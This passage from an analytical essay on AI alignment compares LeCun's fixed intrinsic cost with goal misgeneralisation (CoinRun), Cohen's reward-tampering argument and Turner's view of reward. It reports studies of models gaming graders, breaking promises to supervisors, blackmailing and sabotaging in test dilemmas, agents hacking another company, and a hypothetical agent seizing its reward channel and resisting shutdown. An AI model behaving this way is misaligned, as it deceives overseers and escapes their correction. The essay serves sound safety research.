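The planner chooses a strange plan and gets a cost of 15 instead of 10. Searching more plans makes the error worse, since with a million strange plans the lowest predicted cost falls to about 0.4. In a 2019 experiment by Henaff and colleagues, a simulated car drove off the road in a similar way, although there the errors were in the world model.

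Experience can correct the critic's errors but not the classifier's, because freezing the classifier preserves its mistakes along with its good judgements. If the critic overrates a plan and the agent survives trying it, the intrinsic cost turns out high and the critic adjusts. But if the classifier overrates a situation, the intrinsic cost turns out low, and the critic learns to predict low cost in similar situations.

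Byrnes thinks a penalty for entering unfamiliar situations, like the one that worked for the simulated car, may be a promising approach. But he points out that the obvious versions would also stop the agent from learning new things or doing research, which is what a highly capable agent is meant to do.

Byrnes also rejects the reply that LeCun wrote a vision paper, so the intrinsic cost can be as sketchy as every other part. He argues that anyone proposing to engineer a new intelligent species shouldn't leave the question of whether it would care about people for later, along with the other details. Otherwise, researchers might learn how to build a capable, indifferent agent before anyone knew how to build a kind one. He concedes that human kindness is decent evidence that a solution exists, but that kindness may depend on growing up in a human body among other humans.

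### LeCun's view of the risk

LeCun's public statements suggest how he would respond. In the MIT lecture, he called the fear of a robot takeover a projection of human nature onto machines, arguing that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. This doesn't answer the battery example, because that robot has no desire to dominate anyone and seeks control only to get electricity.

In the same lecture he proposed to solve alignment by trial and error, with tests in isolated computer systems called sandboxes. He added that people already have long experience of designing objectives for humans and for "superhuman entities" through lawmaking. The comparison is useful, but it is an argument against an immutable cost, because courts interpret laws in the light of what people meant and parliaments amend them when someone finds a loophole. Trial and error seems well suited to the knife rule,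 where failures are visible and an engineer can correct the formula before building the next robot. It is less suited to an agent that can tell a test from the real world.

His list of unsolved problems in that lecture overlaps with Byrnes's complaints. It includes planning with inaccurate world models, specifically how to prevent bad plans in uncertain parts of the space. It also includes learning cost functions from observed behaviour, by giving a low cost to what people did. So although he wants the basic drives hard-wired, he doesn't expect engineers to write every part of the cost by hand.

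By October 2026 LeCun was no more worried. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about recent incidents in which AI agents had acted out of control, including one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed poor oversight and system design. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, adding that the sandboxes were leaky.

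He may be right about the cause, and these agents did not have the architecture he recommends. But his own alignment plan also relies on sandboxes. If leading companies can't yet build secure ones, trial and error is riskier than he suggested in 2023. An agent that breaks into another company while doing exactly what it was asked also illustrates how hard it is to write an objective.

### Pixels or learned variables

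The cost function also needs an input, and both obvious choices cause problems. The input could be raw sensor data, such as camera pixels, or the variables that the agent's neural networks have learned to use to describe the world.

Pixels have the advantage that their meaning doesn't change. A fixed function of pixels worked in the 2019 driving experiment because the simulated car's input was a schematic overhead image of the road, with other cars in their own colour channel. But no simple formula can detect joy from the pixels of an ordinary video. A trained classifier might, but it would have all the weaknesses that Byrnes describes.

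Pixels are also unsuitable for LeCun's kind of planning. A JEPA predicts abstract descriptions, not images, so a cost function that needs pixels can't score a predicted state. The critic would have to learn which descriptions tend to be followed by a low cost. The agent would then plan with a learned approximation, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and lose much of the benefit of a known cost.

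In LeCun's paper, the intrinsic cost is a function of learned variables, which come from the perception module or from the world model's predictions. When a reader pointed this out, Byrnes replied that using learned variables might make the classifier generalise better but would create two new difficulties. First, people would have to label the agent's internal states, which they can't read. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, for example, the right label might depend on which of these the agent is representing. Second, the variables keep changing as the agent learns, while the cost function that uses them is supposed to stay the same.

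A small example shows how serious this is. Suppose the agent describes a room with two numbers, $z = (h, b)$, where $h$ measures how happy the people in it look and $b$ how bright it is. The frozen cost is minus the first number, so the agent tries to make people happy. After further training, the network happens to store the same facts in the opposite order, as $z' = (b, h)$. It predicts the future just as well as before. But the cost is now

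$$C(z') = -z'_1 = -b$$

and the agent turns up the lights.

Real networks contain thousands of such numbers, and training can mix them in far more complicated ways. Training for prediction alone does not keep them in place. Hunger presents the same problem, because the planner needs a prediction of how full the battery will be in an imagined future. The engineer can solve it for hunger but not for joy, because a power meter measures the battery's charge and no meter measures joy. The engineer can train part of the world model to predict the power meter's reading, and the real readings then keep correcting that part, whatever happens to the rest of the network.

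### Keeping the variables in place

The simplest solution is to freeze the encoder, as V-JEPA 2 does before training its robot world model. A classifier that reads the encoder's output then always gets the same kind of input. But the agent can no longer learn to see distinctions that the encoder misses, as Burfoot's rabbit needed to. The classifier would also have to work on the world model's predictions, which can still drift away from anything the encoder would produce.

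Another possibility is to train the network so that it always arrives at the same variables. LeCun's recent method, LeJEPA, pushes the descriptions towards a standard bell-shaped distribution that looks the same in every direction. *GURU* (2026) reports a proof from *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote. The proof shows that a world model of this kind recovers the hidden variables of the system it observes, provided the system's rules don't change and chance enters only as added noise.

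This could make retraining much safer, but it wouldn't prevent the accident with the lights. If a distribution looks the same in every direction, swapping or rotating the variables leaves it unchanged, so its shape can't determine which variable comes first. An engineer could correct for this by running the same recorded scenes through the old and new networks and working out the rotation between their outputs. With two variables, two suitable scenes are enough if there is no noise. The harder problem is that joy may not be one of the variables the method recovers. A system's hidden variables are whatever drives its changes, and there may be no single variable for what people mean by joy.

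One reader of Byrnes's post proposed training separate networks to translate the agent's internal states into text, so that people could check the cost function's inputs. The same reader argued that "immutable" should mean "very slow to change". Developers could freeze the upper levels of the world model within each version of the agent and update them together with the cost function between versions, perhaps every five years. This would give people time to check the new cost function, but it would give up much of the continual learning that LeCun wants.

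### When the concepts themselves change

So far the agent has kept the same facts and stored them differently. It may also discover that its old way of dividing up the world was wrong. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in a 2011 paper. If an agent's goal refers to states in its model of the world, and the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined.

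Suppose a robot's old model allows a shirt to be in a heap, flat or folded, and its goal gives these states 0, 5 and 10 points. With better vision, the robot discovers a fourth state, in which the shirt is flat but has a twisted sleeve. De Blanc suggested translating the goal by matching states in which the agent's actions have similar effects. If an attempt to fold the shirt succeeds 30 per cent of the time from a heap, 80 per cent from flat and 55 per cent from the new state, then the new state behaves like an even mixture of heap and flat, so the translated goal gives it 2.5 points.

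This rule is sensible, and the robot can use it, but it preserves how things behave, which may have little to do with why anyone cared about them. The shirt's owner may hate a twisted sleeve or not mind it at all.

John Wentworth described a related difficulty in 2020, which he called the pointers problem. People's values concern things in their own picture of the world, and those things may not correspond to anything in the agent's picture, or even to anything real. His example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person doesn't just want to believe that the ghosts are happy. It is unclear what an agent should do for this person if there are no ghosts.

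Wentworth's problem, unlike de Blanc's, would remain even if the agent's concepts never changed. A rater who marks a frame as joyful relies on a theory of other minds, but the robot gets only the number. Wentworth's point applies to any method of giving an agent a goal, including an ordinary reward, but it is especially awkward for LeCun because his design requires somebody to connect a human concept to the agent's variables once and permanently.

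### Leaving the details to evolution

LeCun has since co-written a proposal, *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026), in which people would write much less of the agent. The agent has one system that learns by observing and another that learns by acting. A fixed controller decides when each system learns and from what, and can supply internal rewards. It responds to signals such as pain, energy level and prediction error, and to simple built-in detectors.

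The detectors can be very crude. The paper reports that infants' preference for faces comes down to a preference for a dark T shape on a white background. This suggests a way around the problem of inputs. A fixed detector reads something close to raw pixels, so what it responds to never changes. It makes the infant look at faces, and the learning systems then build a proper concept of a face from what the infant sees. The detector only has to be right often enough to start this learning.

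But an agent that wanted what the detector measures could satisfy itself with a drawing of a T. Dupoux and colleagues call this danger alignment hacking. They compare it to addiction in animals, whose internal signals can stop matching the needs they evolved to serve. They also warn that the more freedom an agent has in how it learns, the harder it is to guarantee that it stays aligned, and suggest that people may need to be able to audit the controller and intervene in it. This position is more cautious than LeCun's comments to the press, and it seems to conflict with his earlier rule against outside modification.

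In this proposal, a search that imitates evolution designs the controller. People write only the simulated environments and a fitness function, which scores each agent at the end of its life. As in the work of Singh and colleagues on optimal rewards, the designer no longer has to guess which drives will work. But each life gives the search only one data point, so the search would need millions of simulated lives, each with millions of data points. Dupoux and colleagues think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away.

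The fitness function would still have to reward kindness, and a simulated person's joy is only as realistic as the simulation. Byrnes is more optimistic about writing the drives directly. He guesses that the human brain's equivalent of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of code, and that only some of them matter for AI. But he adds that nobody knows what those lines are.

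### Letting the user adjust it

Silver and Sutton's reward network keeps adjusting to the user's reported satisfaction, so nobody has to write a permanent function or define joy in advance. If the agent's concepts change, the user can correct the reward by complaining.

Byrnes replied in April 2025 with a post called *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He argues that such an agent has a reason to get good feedback by any means that works, including deceiving or pressuring the user. Developers would notice clumsy attempts and change the reward, but an agent that understood this would behave well for as long as they could correct it. The method might therefore seem to work until the agent was powerful enough for a failure to be catastrophic. The argument concerns future agents that can model their overseers and plan around them, and it applies only weakly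 to a fitness app that adjusts its advice to a user's sleep.

The agent in LeCun's proposal can't use flattery to get its cost function changed, because the function is fixed. But it still has a reason to flatter people, since his paper suggests that human praise should be one of the things it finds rewarding.

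## What a learner takes its reward to be for

Even when a designer's reward is exactly right, an agent trained on it may learn to pursue something else, because the same rewards can fit more than one goal.

Suppose an agent runs through the levels of a video game and gets a reward for touching a coin, which always lies against the right-hand wall. "Reach the coin" and "go right" then earn the same reward in every episode. If $D$ stands for all the rewards so far, Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two goals as

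$$\frac{P(\text{coin}\mid D)}{P(\text{right}\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid \text{coin})}{P(D\mid \text{right})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{right})}$$

Both goals predict the same rewards, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds never change. The agent can learn a lot about jumping over pits from a million episodes, but nothing about which goal the designer meant. The goal it ends up pursuing depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to settle on some solutions rather than others.

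### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran this experiment in the game CoinRun. They trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. Then they moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

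They call this goal misgeneralisation: in a new situation, the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. It differs from exploiting a badly written reward, which earns a high score, because the CoinRun agent scored badly. *CoinRun* (2023) compared a standard trained agent with a program that chose at random among three rightward moves. The agent did only 3.63 per cent better, and even that gain may have come from avoiding lava and monsters.

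In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. That choice was consistent with its training, because the reward had never distinguished colour from shape.

An agent can learn to pursue a stand-in for the goal even if it doesn't match the reward perfectly. In a third game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Collecting keys was probably easier to learn because the agent did it more often than it earned a reward.

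More varied training helps agents learn the intended goal. CoinRun agents pursued the coin far more often when just 2 per cent of the 100,000 training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. But an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept heading for that corner until the cheese could appear in quite a large area during training.

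*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a way to make better use of rare levels. Suppose the coin is away from the wall in one level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs right still gets about 99.9 per cent of the possible reward, so ordinary training does little to correct it. Regret is the difference between the reward the agent could have earned in a level and the reward it did earn. In the rare level, this agent's regret is the whole reward, so a training method designed to minimize the largest regret will concentrate on that level.

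The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can persist when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on random levels, though they did not always find the ideal policy. These methods can only choose among levels that the designer's generator can produce, so if the generator always puts the coin at the wall, running right has no regret on any of them.

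### When the reward signal is one of the candidates

A designer can resolve some ambiguities about what a reward is for, for example by moving a coin without changing the reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that one ambiguity can't be resolved this way, because an agent can't separate the message about its goal from what the message refers to.

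Michael Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as a reward. Nobody has to write a reward function, and the box is never wrong. Still, everything the agent has experienced is consistent with its reward being either the number on the box or the number the camera sees.

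The agent can find out by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It will receive a reward of 1, which rules out the first explanation. After that, the best way to collect reward is to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering.

The designers could try to prevent this by holding up pieces of paper during training and pressing a button that cancels the resulting rewards. But then the agent can conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees unless somebody presses the button. Every correction has to reach the agent through some physical channel, so the agent can always explain its reward in terms of that channel. It may conclude that sending the reward was itself what pleased its designers, and Cohen and colleagues write that "no observation can refute that".

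Whether the test is worth running depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the box usually shows 0.8, the agent gives the camera explanation a probability of 1 per cent, and the time spent testing loses it 1 unit of reward. If the camera explanation is right, the agent can gain 0.2 per step from then on. Its expected gain is $0.01 \times 0.2 = 0.002$ per step, which takes 500 steps to make up for the lost reward, so an agent that looks only 100 steps ahead wouldn't run the test.

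The argument has six assumptions. Cohen discusses how each might fail in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

| Assumption about an advanced agent | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | The agent never asks where its reward comes from |
| It plans rationally and understands the value of information | Its designers make it pessimistic, or keep it close to human behaviour |
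| It has no strong bias towards the explanation its designers intended | It has only ever seen a chessboard, so "reward comes from winning" is by far the simplest explanation |
| It can test the explanations cheaply | It plans only a short way ahead, or has stopped learning |
| It can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out | Its designers seal it in a box with its operator during each episode |
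| It can beat less capable opponents, including us, if winning is possible | Nobody ever builds an agent that advanced |

Cohen concludes that such an agent would take control of the world's resources to protect its reward. He limits this to agents powerful enough to resist being switched off, and doesn't claim that merely human-level AI would do it.

The third assumption seems the easiest to doubt. The CoinRun agent had two explanations for its reward, and its inductive bias led it to favor one without testing either. Cohen replies that a more advanced agent would try the likelier explanation, see what reward followed and adjust. An agent that is certain of one explanation without evidence would also be less capable. The CoinRun agent couldn't have adjusted, since it was no longer learning from reward when the researchers moved the coin.

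### Does a trained agent want reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) rejects the premise that a trained agent is trying to get reward. Turner's argument starts from the effect of reward in a policy gradient method, where it changes the agent's habits of thought and action without the agent needing any concept of reward.

Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen whatever led the robot to do that, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. The robot wasn't thinking about the button, so nothing strengthens an interest in it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has little reason to press it. Pressing the button would train the robot to press buttons, and a robot that wants rubbish in bins can foresee that less rubbish would then end up in bins.

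Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution likewise selected animals for passing on their genes, but people mostly want other things.

Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms end up with the policy that maximises reward. Turner points out that the theorems' conditions fail in the real world, where a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a maximiser of predicted reward, would seize its reward signal. He later added a note saying that his essay is about model-free policy gradient methods.

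Cohen has a good reply for some tasks. Suppose an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must work out in the first few attempts what earns points, and then pursue that. An agent trained on many such tasks must therefore be able to pursue reward deliberately, and Cohen expects it to try the same strategy elsewhere. He also rejects the comparison with people, because they have innate drives and so do not learn everything they want from reward.

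But an agent that can pursue a score doesn't necessarily care about scores in general. A person can work out the rules of a game, play to win, and lose interest when it ends. The video games show that a capable agent must be able to pursue a score, but Cohen's argument also requires that this ability come to govern the rest of the agent's behaviour.

Cohen and Turner are also partly talking about different agents. Cohen's agent chooses actions because it predicts they will bring reward, so reward is its aim by design. MuZero searches for moves in a similar way. Turner's agent has a policy shaped by past rewards, and its aims, if it has any, are whatever training happened to produce. Cohen and Turner agree about behaviour in simple worlds. Cohen says his phrase "believes reward comes from winning at chess" means the same as someone else's "just wants to win at chess".

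Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Ordinary training can't reveal this preference, because reward and task completion occur together. To test for it, researchers have to change what the agent believes about its reward while keeping the task the same, and see whether its behaviour changes.

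### Language models that know about their graders

Language models are a hard case for Turner's view, and he wrote in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed this case. Before a language model gets its first reward, it has been trained on text about reinforcement learning and about graders, the programs or models that score answers. If it reasons about its grader while solving a problem and the answer earns a reward, training can directly strengthen that habit.

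Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained models on invented articles and textbooks that presented the grader's preferences as fact. Stating the preferences in a prompt wasn't reliable, because models sometimes recognise such a statement as a test.

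For example, one copy of a model learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. If the first copy used list comprehensions in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 percentage points. The test compares two copies because documents about list comprehensions might make any model use more of them.

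The researchers applied this to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's model o3, before any safety training. Over 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, while preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. They then tried a more serious conflict. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it couldn't finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

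| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model kept most of its promises when it believed honesty earned reward and broke most of them when it believed the opposite. A developer who saw only the 9 per cent figure could easily have concluded that the model was honest.

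Learning to exploit rewards made this much worse. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests had a gap of 86 points on list comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Choosing a style of loop has nothing to do with cheating, so the effects of the training had spread beyond the behavior it rewarded. The effect was much smaller in a second model, Kimi K2.5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* notes that this matches Redwood's view that Kimi had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

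Højmark and colleagues also cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, in which training models to exploit rewards made them misbehave more on unfamiliar prompts. Developers can reduce this effect with "inoculation prompting", which brings the instructions closer to the behaviour that training rewards, but it doesn't always prevent bad generalisation.

These results count against a strong version of Turner's claim, at least for language models. In one transcript, a late o3 checkpoint chose reward over the task. It was asked for a random odd number but answered 4 after noticing stray data that suggested a grader rewarded even numbers. But the researchers picked this transcript as an example, and their experiments don't show that any model reliably makes such choices. Their measure also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that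 seeks it to avoid being modified. The way the behaviour grew fits Turner's account of how reward works, since training can reinforce thoughts about reward once a model has them.

Other evidence supports this. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) study models' reasoning about oversight outside the scenario they are given. OpenAI reports that such reasoning increased during reinforcement learning in o3 and newer models, both in games and in tests of alignment and ability.

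More training on the same rewards may not solve the problem. A model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward earns as much reward as one that pursues what its developers intended, so the rewards can't separate them.

### Giving the reasons as well as the answers

If examples of good behaviour fit several motives, a developer can try to teach the motive directly. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* with Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

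Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI does the right thing. They then had the AI in the examples also discuss its ethics and values. In a third, quite different dataset, a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice.

| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, right action | 30 million | 15% |
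| Similar dilemmas, right action with reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice matched the best result from the test-like examples with about 1/28 as much text. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated check for misbehaviour. The broader check matters because a model trained on cases like the test can pass the test without improving much elsewhere, which makes the remaining problems harder to find.

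As with the coin, ten thousand refusals to blackmail someone fit both the rule "don't blackmail people" and the rule "don't take the bait in stories like this one". Adding an explanation that mentions honesty or other people's rights makes the narrow rule fit less well.

The experiment doesn't prove that the reasons themselves reduced misbehaviour. Claude produced the advice by rewriting each answer to agree better with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent, even though the answers still gave advice on ethical dilemmas. The rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways at once.

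Other kinds of text helped too. In one experiment, a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In another, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Variety also helped, as it did in CoinRun. When the researchers added tools and more complicated instructions to simple training conversations, the model improved faster on the dilemmas, although it never needed the tools.

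Most of these experiments used supervised training on written examples, though Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from using such dilemmas in reinforcement learning. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit rewards in an environment that encourages doing so. They say developers also need to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.

### Whether a built-in cost escapes the problem

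LeCun's agent doesn't have to guess its cost function, because the function is part of the agent. If the function recognises coins correctly, training on any number of levels with the coin at the wall won't turn it into a preference for walls. This removes the ambiguity from the built-in part of the cost.

The critic, however, still learns from examples. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic in their CoinRun agent, which had learned from a perfectly accurate reward. They showed it 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. It gave high values to the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference to its values.

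LeCun's agent could make the same mistake whenever its goal lies beyond its planning horizon. Suppose touching the coin has an intrinsic cost of −10 and everything else has a cost of 0. The agent plans ten steps ahead and uses the critic to predict the future cost from where each plan ends. After training with coins only at the wall, the critic predicts −9 near the wall and −2 in the middle of the level. If the coin is now 15 steps to the left and the wall is ten steps to the right, no plan reaches the coin, so the choice depends only on the critic's predictions and the agent goes right. If the coin were five steps away, a plan to reach it would include the true cost of −10, and the agent would choose that plan.

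Unlike the CoinRun agent, this one can correct its critic when it reaches the wall and finds no coin, because its cost function keeps working after training.

The fast policy that copies the planner could introduce another error, because a copy can generalise differently from the original. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest value to positions next to the end wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value the wall and the policy had learned to go right, rather than to get the coin.

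A known cost also leaves Cohen's problem partly unsolved. In his essay, he argues that a planning agent with a known reward function has no reason to tamper with the function, because it needn't model the function as something it can change. But the agent can still tamper with the function's inputs. A robot whose built-in cost depends only on a power meter's reading could charge its battery or alter the meter, and either would lower the cost.

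LeCun's agent applies its cost to a description of the world, which could help if the description distinguishes a full battery from a false reading. But the world model learns that description by predicting what the sensors will report. In ordinary training data, the meter reading always matches the battery's charge, so the model can predict accurately whichever of the two the description represents. To separate them, the designers would need examples in which the meter is wrong, and an independent way for the agent to detect the true charge.
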